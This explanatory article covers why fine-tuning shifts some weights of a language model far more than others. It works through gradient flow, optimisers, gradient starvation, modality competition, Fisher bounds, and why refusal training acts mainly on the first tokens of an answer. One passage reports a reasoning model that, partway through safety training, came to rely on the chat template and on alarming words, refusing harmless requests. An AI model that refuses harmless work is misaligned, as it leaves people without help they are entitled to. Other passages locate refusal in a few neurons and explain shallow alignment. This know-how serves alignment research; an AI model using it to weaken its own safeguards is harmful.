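# Why a uniform training signal changes some model components far more than others

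## What it means for training to change one component more than another

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on a large body of general text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or lose particular knowledge. Safety fine-tuning is any further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful answers.

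Each of these later stages scores the model's output with one number, the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. For every weight, the training software computes a gradient: the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. In the simplest procedure each weight then takes a small step against its own gradient, many times over:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is one weight, L is the loss and η is the step size. The training signal is uniform in that L is the same for every weight. But the gradients can differ by orders of magnitude between weights, and so can the total changes they produce.

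Training often changes some components of a network much more than others. A component here is any part that researchers can examine separately, such as a weight, a neuron or a layer. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model of orbital trajectories on a narrow task changed the first five layers by less than 2% of their original size and the deeper ones by more than 10%. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), which concerns language models as tutors, between 75% and 93% of the change was in a single matrix at the end of the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) traces much of the refusal of harmful text to roughly a hundred neurons per model.

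The evidence for the refusal neurons differs in kind from the evidence for the other examples. Refusals fall when researchers disable these neurons, but that doesn't show how much training changed them. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from conflating a component's effect on behavior with how much training changed it.

### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each module adds its output to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream.

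Attention carries information between tokens through heads that work in parallel. Each head has query and key weights, which determine the tokens it draws on, and value weights, which determine what it takes from them. An output matrix then adds the heads' combined result to the residual stream.

The MLP works on each token separately. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write it as a sum over neurons:

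MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ(x) · vᵢ

The number mᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i when the incoming vector is x, and vᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron contributes in proportion to that activity. Many researchers think a model stores facts in these value vectors. Each layer also has normalisation weights, which rescale each coordinate of the vector separately. There are only thousands of these weights, while a matrix has millions. After the last layer, the output projection matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Most of the change in the tutoring models was in this matrix.

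A model that accepts another modality (type of input), such as images or audio, usually has two further parts. An encoder turns the image or sound into a series of vectors, and a small projector translates those vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the image case as

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

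where E is the encoder, P the projector and f the language model. The language model receives the projected image x followed by the embedded question q, and assigns a probability to the answer a. The parts differ enormously in size: about 400 million weights in their encoder, 50 million in the projector and 743 billion in the largest language model.

### What each training method optimises

Let ℓ(x, y) be the negative log probability a model assigns to answer y after prompt x. A low ℓ means the model is likely to produce that answer. Here y⁺ is a preferred answer, such as a refusal of a harmful request, and y⁻ is a rejected one.

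Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by minimising ℓ(x, y⁺). Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge or abilities, also pushes unwanted answers away. In the version that Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, analysed, training minimises

ℓ(x, y⁺) − γ · ℓ(x, y⁻)

so that the unwanted answer becomes less likely as the preferred one becomes more so. The constant γ sets the balance.

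Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from the same pairs but measures progress against a fixed copy of the starting model. Let Δ(y) = ℓ_start(x, y) − ℓ(x, y), which is positive when answer y has become more likely since training began. DPO maximises

log σ(β · Δ(y⁺) − γ · Δ(y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are constants. The score rises when the model's preference for y⁺ over y⁻ grows relative to where it started.

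Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds an intermediate step. Developers first train a reward model on human comparisons of answers. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual goal as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

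where r is the reward and the KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities π have drifted from those of the starting model. This penalty restrains outputs, not weights. A large change to a matrix costs nothing under it if the output probabilities stay the same.

None of these objectives has a term for a particular layer, head or neuron, but some unlearning methods do. Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe a family of these methods that scrambles the model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten. A loss on one layer's activity gives no gradient to the layers after it.

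### Freezing and masks

Some unevenness is deliberate. Developers can freeze a component, which means holding its weights fixed while other weights train. A frozen component still takes part in the computation, and gradients still pass back through it to earlier components. In the vision system above, the encoder and the language model were frozen and only the projector trained. The gradient for every projector weight passed back through the whole language model without changing it.

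Developers of multimodal models differ in which components they freeze. According to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), modern models typically train in two stages with the same loss, first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together. In the second stage of training Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model, the encoder, projector and language model were all unfrozen (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). An encoder that did not change may therefore have had a weak gradient, or its developers may have frozen it.

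A mask does the same thing for individual weights. It assigns each weight a 1 or a 0, and the software multiplies each gradient by that number before taking the step, so weights with a 0 don't change. Masks can also vary with the training text. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) split the personal details of invented people into six groups. Training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers therefore knew in advance which weights would hold which details.

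Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights. It replaces a layer's output W₀x with W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the original matrix and A and B are small new matrices that training can change. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) also froze A and used a mask to choose which entries of B training could change.

### Measuring the size and shape of an update

An update is the difference between a model's weights after and before a stage of training. For a matrix that goes from W to W′, its relative change is

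‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The percentages for the orbital model are relative changes. Those for the tutoring models are shares of the whole update's energy, which usually means its squared norm. A large matrix can take most of an update's energy and still change little in proportion to its size, so figures of the two kinds are not comparable.

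Update sparsity ignores size and counts weights:

1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights)

The number of weights counted as changed depends on how large a difference counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001. With that tolerance, 81% of the weights in one 7-billion-weight mathematics model count as unchanged, and with a tolerance a thousand times stricter, 52% do. A sparse update, which changes few weights, need not produce a sparse model, in which most weights are zero, because the unchanged weights are mostly nonzero.

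The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Rank is easy to confuse with sparsity, but two updates to a 4×4 matrix with a norm of 2 show the difference. Update A adds 0.1 to each of the four diagonal entries and leaves the other twelve unchanged. Update B adds 0.05 to all sixteen entries.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 10% | 10% |
| Update sparsity | 75% | 0% |
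| Rank | 4 (full) | 1 |
| Effect on the output for input (1, −1, 0, 0) | adds (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | none |

Update B changes every weight, but its effect depends only on the sum of the inputs, so it doesn't change the output for any input that sums to zero. Update A changes a quarter of the weights and affects the output for every nonzero input. Like Update B, a LoRA update can change every weight, but its rank cannot exceed the small inner dimension of the two matrices multiplied to form it.

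Researchers can compare two training runs by measuring how much their sets of changed weights overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in at least one. If two runs each change 20 weights out of 100 and share 10, the index is 10/30, or 33%. Chance would give about 4 shared weights and an index of 11%, and an overlap means little without that baseline. Mukherjee and colleagues use a one-sided measure, the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. In this example it is 50%, against 20% by chance, so the two runs look more alike on this measure than on the Jaccard index.

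### Three questions about a component

All of these measures describe which weights moved, and anyone with the two saved versions of a model can calculate them. Finding the components a behaviour depends on, called localisation, is a separate task that requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers disable a component and see what behaviour disappears. In activation patching, they copy internal activity from one run or model into another and see what behaviour returns. Finding which components could have been trained to produce the same behaviour requires new training runs with different masks.

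A hypothetical model shows how much the answers can differ. The model refuses a harmful prompt whenever a score exceeds 1. The score is detector × link + bypass, where each name stands for one weight. A fourth weight, courtesy, affects only whether replies open with an apology. Before training, the score is 2 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, so the model complies. Its developers freeze the detector and the bypass and fine-tune the model on polite refusals, which raises the score to 1.2.

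| Weight | Before | After | Score if set to zero after training | Value that would give 1.2 if it alone had trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Link | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bypass | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Courtesy | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | none |

Training changed the courtesy weight most, but refusal does not depend on that weight. Refusal depends on the detector, which training did not change. Training also left the bypass unchanged, and refusal does not depend on it, although training the bypass would have worked.

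In real models, the weights that change most are sometimes also the ones that matter most. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), researchers ranked weights by how much they had changed and copied only the largest changes into the original model. The top 10% of changes produced most of the improvement, and the bottom half produced almost none. The researchers used an evolutionary training method that adds random noise to all weights, which may be why so many of the small changes were useless.

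In other cases, how far the weights move does not match how much the model's behaviour changes. Sehanobish and Lovering trained LoRA adapters with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When they trained only a random subset of entries, the weights moved about as far as in a well-chosen subset, but the model's predictions hardly differed from those of the original. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote a behavioural adjustment directly into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The behaviour often reverted substantially, but fine-tuning reversed no more than 2% of the edit in any run. A system can also depend on a component that training leaves unchanged. The vision system scored 56.8% with images and 42.3% without them on MMMU-Pro, a test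 of questions about pictures and diagrams, and the language model that reasons out those answers kept all its original weights.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a model stores a fact does not necessarily tell an engineer where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to its subject, which made the right answer unlikely, then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They then overwrote the fact with a false one at various layers, using a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8%. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble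 the localisation test, the localisation result did correlate with editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

Which components can be trained effectively also depends on the training method. With SFT on general instructions, Sehanobish and Lovering raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's average score from 53.0% to 61.6% by training 50,000 randomly chosen adapter entries, close to the 62.4% they got by training the full adapter. With GRPO on school mathematics, training 10,000 random entries raised the same model's score only from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 entries chosen by their gradients raised it to 64.2%. The contrast was much weaker in models that had already been trained on instructions.

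The answer also depends on how strictly one tests for "the same behaviour". Lee, Hwang and colleagues looked at what their models could still produce after unlearning, and found that it worked about as well in value vectors that had not stored the facts as in those that had. Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the erased details, and in their models the erasure held up when training had targeted the weights that stored those details.

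## Theory: why one loss produces unequal changes

A weight's gradient depends on where the weight sits in the network and on what passes through it. The chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into three factors:

gradient = (error at the output) × (signal entering the weight) × (path from the weight to the output)

The error is the gap between the model's output and the target, and all weights share it. The signal is the number that a weight multiplies. The path is the rate at which the output responds to what the weight passes on. Two weights in the same network can have enormously different signals and paths.

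The hypothetical refusal model with score = detector × link + bypass is a small example of this. Before training, the detector is 2 and the link is 0.1, so the score changes at a rate of 2 with the link and 0.1 with the detector. If the developers had frozen nothing, the first training step would have moved the link twenty times as far as the detector because the detector was already large. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, which has many such asymmetries.

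When a matrix receives a vector h, the gradient for the entry in row i and column j is δᵢhⱼ, where δᵢ is the error carried back to output i. If hⱼ is zero, all of column j gets no gradient. In the MLP formula Σᵢ mᵢ(x) · vᵢ, the gradient for the value vector vᵢ is proportional to the neuron's activity mᵢ(x), so vᵢ doesn't change if the neuron is inactive on all the training prompts.

### Two pathways with one error

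Suppose a model has a text input of 2 and an image input of 0.2. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability), and outputs

p = σ(2 · w_text + 0.2 · w_image)

The target is 1 and the loss is −log p, so the gradient for each weight is −(1 − p) times its input. Both weights start at zero, so p = 0.5 and the error 1 − p, which both gradients share, is also 0.5.

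With a step size of 0.5, the text weight moves to 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and the image weight to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The text pathway now adds 1.00 to the logit and the image pathway adds 0.01. A tenfold difference between the inputs becomes a hundredfold difference between the contributions because each input scales the gradient and then multiplies the new weight.

The output has risen to about 0.73, so the shared error has fallen to about 0.27. The text pathway caused nearly all of that drop, but the smaller error also slows the growth of the image weight. On the second step the image weight gains 0.027, whereas it would have gained 0.050 if the image had been the only input.

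With the image alone, the model's output after the first step is about 0.5025, almost the same as the starting guess. A developer who tested only text and image together would see an output of 0.73 and could easily conclude that both pathways had learned.

### The optimiser alters the pattern

Most language model developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this divides each gradient by its own size, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size.

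| After one step | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Text weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image weight | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Text contribution to the logit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image contribution to the logit | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Remaining error | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Output with the image alone | 0.5025 | 0.525 |

Under Adam, the two weights move equally far, so comparing them before and after training would show no imbalance, even though the text pathway still contributes ten times as much to the output. The steps also shrink much less than the error does. With Adam's usual settings, the second step is still 0.47 for both weights after the error has halved, because dividing by the gradient's recent size cancels most of its shrinkage.

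A small gradient need not produce a small update, which matters for any explanation based on gradients. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. AdamW enlarges the steps of weights whose past gradients were small. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches of data, does no such rescaling and produced much sparser updates. RMSProp, which rescales gradients as AdamW does but keeps no running average of the gradients themselves, produced dense updates. This suggests that the rescaling spreads the changes across more weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that rescaling matters less for the success of reinforcement learning than for that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and that SGD trained their models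 surprisingly well.

### Gradient starvation

The slowdown of the image weight is a small example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term while studying how often a feature appears rather than how strong it is. In its simplified setting, every example of a class contains one feature, and only some also contain another. The network learns the common feature quickly, which reduces its error on all the examples and leaves little gradient for learning the rarer feature.

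A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), gave the effect a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that strengthening one feature leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a network that classifies examples into two groups. The proof assumes a very wide network whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights, and a loss that includes a penalty on large weights.

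Starvation is defined by where training ends, so its effect can be permanent. In the two-pathway model, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss makes training settle where each weight equals 10 times the remaining error times its input. With both inputs present, the remaining error is about 0.066 and the image weight ends at 0.13, six-sevenths below the 0.91 it would reach without the text input.

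*Gradient Starvation* also includes a small experiment with points in a plane. Both coordinates helped to separate the two classes, but a slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate sufficient by itself. After the shift, a network with 500 hidden units learned to use only that coordinate. Neither longer training, dropout, weight decay nor a switch to Adam made the network use the other coordinate. Replacing the penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on its output scores did. In the linearised theory, this removes the coupling between the features.

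*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety training of reasoning models and divides one reinforcement learning run into three phases. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose fast and the model came to depend on the chat template, the fixed formatting around the user's message. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence weakened, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, which suggests that it was reacting to alarming words. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the training signal shrank, which left little gradient for learning the harder feature, whether the user actually intends harm.

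The last part of this account follows from how GRPO works. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes no training signal. If 99% of answers earn full marks and each group has eight answers, about 92% of groups contribute none. The link to starvation is less certain, since Liu and colleagues call it an intuition and support it with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model. Their curves are consistent with a model learning shortcuts first, but don't show that the shortcuts prevented it from learning intent.

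### Competition between modalities

In a multimodal model the starved feature can be an entire input pathway. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, analysed a classifier with one encoder for sound and one for images. Its output is

f(x) = W_a · φ_a(x) + W_v · φ_v(x) + b

where φ_a and φ_v are the outputs of the two encoders, W_a and W_v are the classifier's weights for them, and b is a constant. The gradient for W_a is the output error times φ_a, and the gradient for the sound encoder is the same error passed back through W_a. Nothing from the image side enters except through the error. When one modality predicts well, the error falls and the other encoder stops improving, exactly as in the two-pathway model.

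Peng and colleagues tested this on VGGSound, a collection of videos selected for their sounds. The joint model classified events better than a model with either input alone. But when they froze its encoders and trained a new classifier on each, both encoders did worse than encoders trained separately. The gap was larger for the image encoder, as expected in a collection built around sound. They then shrank the gradient of whichever modality was ahead, and both encoders improved. Their method also adds random noise to the gradients, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the imbalance alone.

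In these examples the stronger input always wins. In the theory of Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, chance also plays a part. They proved that a simplified two-modality network, trained from random weights, can fit its training data perfectly while one of its encoders learns almost nothing useful about some classes. The encoder for a class grows roughly according to

Γ ← Γ + η · A · Γ^(q−1), with q ≥ 3

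where Γ measures how well the encoder's best neuron matches the relevant feature, η is the step size and A is a number of moderate size. Growth that depends on a power of Γ greatly exaggerates small leads. In the continuous version with q = 3 and ηA = 1, a neuron that starts at 0.11 reaches 11 by time 9, and a neuron that starts at 0.10 reaches only 1. Whichever modality gets ahead in this way reduces the error, and the other stays near its starting level until training is almost over. A stronger signal improves a modality's odds, but even a far weaker one wins with a probability that does not vanish.

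The theorem covers networks that have single-layer encoders and combine the modalities only at the end. Experiments on less restricted networks suggest the same result. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) reports training dozens of models per task across many learning rates. On every task, many of the models relied on one modality and ignored the other.

A language model with an added image encoder starts with a text pathway that is already extensively trained, not randomly initialized, and refusal examples written in text strengthen that pathway further. The theory therefore gives reason to expect safety training on mixed inputs to favour the text pathway, although Huang and colleagues did not analyse pretrained encoders. An imbalance is not always harmful. *PDMP* (2026) argues against balancing modalities as a general rule and proposes giving the larger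 gradient to whichever modality performs better.

### The Fisher bound

The examples so far have few enough parts to trace each gradient by hand. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, derived a limit that applies to every weight of a language model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let

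hᵢ(x, y) = ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ

be the rate at which the log probability of that answer changes with weight i. The diagonal Fisher value of the weight is the average square of this rate over answers that the model itself writes:

Fᵢ = E[hᵢ(x, y)²]

If Fᵢ is small, a slight change to the weight hardly affects the probabilities of the model's usual answers. Fᵢ depends on the model and the prompts but not on any reward or example answer, so researchers can compute it before training begins.

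The derivation starts from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. A change that makes some answers likelier must make others less likely, and it follows that hᵢ averages to zero over the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning the gradient of the expected reward is E[r · hᵢ]. Because hᵢ averages to zero, one can subtract the mean reward r̄ for the prompt without changing the result:

gᵢ = E[(r − r̄) · hᵢ]

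By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] · √Fᵢ

The first factor, the scale of the learning signal, is the same for every weight. For a reward of 0 or 1, it is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The second factor varies from weight to weight.

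For SFT the bound has the same form, with w − 1 in place of r − r̄, where w is the probability of an answer in the example data divided by its probability under the model. If the examples look just like the model's own answers, w is 1 and the expected gradient is zero. If the model would almost never write them, w is very large and the bound permits large gradients even for weights with low Fisher values. This happens when a model that seldom refuses is trained on refusals, so the bound is more informative for reinforcement learning on the model's own answers than for the first round of refusal training. The derivation does not cover DPO, but it does cover two forms of distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model.

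In the two-pathway model, the gradients equal the bound exactly. At the start, √F is 1 for the text weight and 0.1 for the image weight, and the signal's scale is 1, so the gradients have sizes 1 and 0.1 respectively.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. They estimated Fisher values from 800 prompts and gradients from 300 different prompts, then ranked all the weights by each measure. The top 1% by Fisher value contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% for a random choice. Before training, they also selected the weights with the highest Fisher values and froze the rest. Training only 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the improvement that full training gave on a mathematics test, and training 5% produced 99%. Randomly chosen sets of weights of the same sizes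 did much worse.

The choice of weights stayed useful because the Fisher pattern changed slowly. After 1,000 training steps, 73% of the weights that had started in the top 1% were still there.

At each position in an answer, a weight's Fisher value is the variance, across possible next tokens, of its effect on their logits. The value is low if the weight raises all the likely tokens together, since their probabilities then change little. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that favours drinks would raise both "tea" and "coffee" and barely affect the choice between them. Before training, the average Fisher value was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and by step 1,000 it was 4%. So weights tend to affect the likely tokens in similar ways. This helps explain why most Fisher values are low, but not why particular weights have low values and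 others don't.

The bound has two limits. First, although a low Fisher value forces the expected gradient to be small for a given signal, a high value does not guarantee a large one. For example, a weight that controls whether answers open with an apology may have a high Fisher value, but its expected gradient is zero if the reward does not depend on apologies. Second, the bound describes the expected gradient at a single step, while the final update depends on thousands of steps, the noise in each, and the optimiser, which may enlarge the steps that the bound keeps small.

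The mask experiment shows that high-Fisher weights are enough for most of the learning, but not that they are necessary. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that arbitrary random masks can also succeed in reinforcement learning. It suggests that each step may change the output probabilities only slightly, which confines training to a few effective directions that many subsets of weights can reproduce. However, random masks performed poorly for Zhang and colleagues, and Sehanobish and Lovering's model learned almost nothing when they trained 10,000 random adapter entries. Differences in the number of trainable weights, the model or the optimiser could each explain the disagreement. If random masks do work at some size, weights don't need high Fisher values to support learning, though high values may still explain why unrestricted training moves those weights most.

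### The Three-Gate Theory

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the same concentration of changes with its Three-Gate Theory. The theory starts from the observation that separate reinforcement learning runs from one pretrained model tend to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. Each "gate" is a stage that limits or redirects the update.

The first gate limits how much each step can change the model's answers. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so the new output probabilities stay close to the old ones even without an explicit penalty. If the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is at most K, and the Fisher curvature along the step is at least μ, the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ).

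The second gate is the geometry that pretraining has left behind. A trained weight matrix acts strongly on a few directions of its input and weakly on the rest. Zhu and colleagues argue that a short step leaves the strong directions in place and goes into flatter ones, where it disturbs the model less. Their inequality for this is

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

where ΔW is the update, γ is the gap in strength between the strong directions and the next strongest, and the angle measures how far the strong directions have turned. The inequality does limit the turning. It doesn't prove that updates avoid the strong directions, because an update that only strengthened one of them would satisfy it too. The evidence for avoidance is empirical. The researchers identified "principal weights", the entries that are largest once a matrix is reduced to its strongest directions, and found that reinforcement learning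 changed fewer of them than chance would predict.

Numerical precision is the third gate. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A stored weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, and a weight just above 1 only in steps of about 0.008. Rounding erases smaller changes. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't attribute the whole pattern to rounding, because the training software keeps the optimiser's numbers in a 32-bit format and rounding cannot explain why visible changes appear in similar places across different runs.

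To test the second gate, they altered the geometry of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without altering what the model computes. In an attention head, the value matrix V and the output matrix O act one after the other. For any rotation R,

(O · Rᵀ) · (R · V) = O · V

so the rotated pair gives the same outputs as the original while every stored number differs. The researchers rotated layer 25 in this way. In layer 20 they also changed the order of the heads. They then trained the altered model and compared the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. In the two altered layers the overlap fell to chance. In all the other layers it stayed high.

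The experiment shows convincingly that where the changes occur depends on how the pretrained weights happen to encode the function, not only on the data, reward and algorithm. But it gives little support to the specific claim about strong and weak directions. By the chain rule, rotating V also rotates its gradient, which spreads each row's gradient over many rows. Fisher values for single weights get mixed in the same way. Almost any account that traces updates to gradients therefore predicts that the overlap will collapse. Reordering the heads is even less informative, because it moves weights to new positions regardless of why they change.

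In a more direct test of the theory, Zhu and colleagues used masks to train only the principal weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model in one run and mainly the non-principal and small ones in another. The second run, which left out the large principal weights and let about 70% of the weights change, followed ordinary training closely and reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal weights worked worst. They also found the avoidance of principal weights in a model trained with DPO, a common alignment method. Their argument for the first gate is harder to apply to DPO, because it depends on the model learning from its own current answers, and DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

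The Three-Gate Theory and the Fisher bound seem to make opposite predictions. Fisher values measure how sharply the output probabilities respond to a change in a weight, which is the same curvature that sets the step length in the first gate. Under the Three-Gate Theory, updates go towards low curvature, but Zhang and colleagues find the largest gradients where Fisher values, and so curvature, are high.

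The two-pathway model shows how both can hold. Changing one weight by Δ changes the output probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½FΔ², where F is 1 for the text weight and 0.01 for the image weight. If a step may change the probabilities by a KL divergence of at most 0.005, the text weight can move by up to 0.1 and the image weight by up to 1. The text weight's gradient, however, is ten times as large. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so it changes the text weight more. Adam changes both equally. A method that moved each weight as far as the KL limit allows would change the image weight more.

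So neither the limit on output change nor the gradient can by itself determine which weights move. The two papers also use different measures. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature because measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation, and they count changes that are still visible after rounding, a measure biased towards small weights. Zhang and colleagues rank gradients before any rounding. Measuring Fisher values for the principal weights would show whether the two accounts conflict. For now, the Fisher account has the firmer mathematics, and the Three-Gate Theory covers more of the steps between a gradient and a stored weight.

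### Why refusal training acts mostly on the first tokens

Aligned models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern known as shallow safety alignment. In refusal training, the loss for an answer is a sum with one term per token, and the error for each term is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token. A base model that would comply gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, so the error there is close to 1. Once "I'm sorry, but I can't" is in place, the base model can continue the refusal without further training, so the later errors are smaller.

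Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives each next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. They call this property autoregressive consistency. It implies that, at those later positions,

‖∇p‖ < C · √(2ε)

where ∇p is the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights and C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. As ε shrinks, the later tokens contribute less and less to the gradient, under both SFT and DPO. The theorem extends this over many steps of gradient descent: the later probabilities stay close to those of the base model throughout.

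The weak point is the assumption. The researchers tested it by measuring next-token probabilities in the base versions of two Llama models, using 256 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. As they expected, the probabilities rose steeply after the first few positions, but they levelled off near 0.5. The researchers describe this as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption, since 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible. But at ε = 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound is C, while the part of the gradient that √(2ε) is meant to limit can never exceed 0.5. The inequality therefore rules nothing out unless the probabilities are above 0.875.

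The theorem also limits the total distance the weights can travel, because the largest step size it permits is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the first tokens, so the theorem does not show that the weights can learn to refuse within that distance.

A weaker assumption might better explain why the later tokens contribute little. The expected SFT gradient is zero when the example answers are distributed like the model's own, by the identity behind the Fisher bound. Suppose that, after the opening words of a refusal, the examples' continuations follow the base model's distribution. The average gradient from the later tokens is then zero even if no single token has a probability above 0.5, because the gradients from examples with different wordings cancel. Real refusal data often repeats a few stock phrases, so the match would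 be imperfect and some gradient would remain.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence behind them and influence every later prediction, so the weights responsible for them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, they measured a KL divergence between the aligned and base models of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later on. This confirms that the models differ more at early tokens, but it doesn't favour their explanation, since autoregressive consistency predicts the same decline. Their claim about chains of dependence is also doubtful for SFT, where the model reads the correct earlier tokens and the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers.

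Neither explanation identifies which weights change, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, but they do narrow the possibilities. The model predicts the first token of its answer from its activations at the end of the prompt, after processing the request and the closing markers of the chat template. If that token supplies most of the gradient, the activations entering the weights come from the request and the template. That would favour components that respond to a harmful request and affect the first token. It could also make the template the kind of shortcut that Liu and colleagues observed.

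## Comparing weights before and after training

Developers often publish a model's weights from before and after a stage of training, so anyone can subtract one set from the other to see where they changed. The number format in which developers store weights is much of the reason that reinforcement learning at first appears to leave most of a model unchanged.

### The sparsity measurements

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten published pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Depending on the pair, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged.

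The changes were spread across layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every attention and MLP matrix. Only the normalisation weights hardly changed. The update matrices had an average rank above 99% of the maximum, unlike the low-rank updates that LoRA produces.

The type of algorithm mattered less than the training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a mathematics model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left fewer than 8% unchanged. A penalty on drifting from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without). They concluded that updates are sparse when the training text resembles what the model would write. Many of these comparisons, though, use models from different developers, who may also have used different learning rates.

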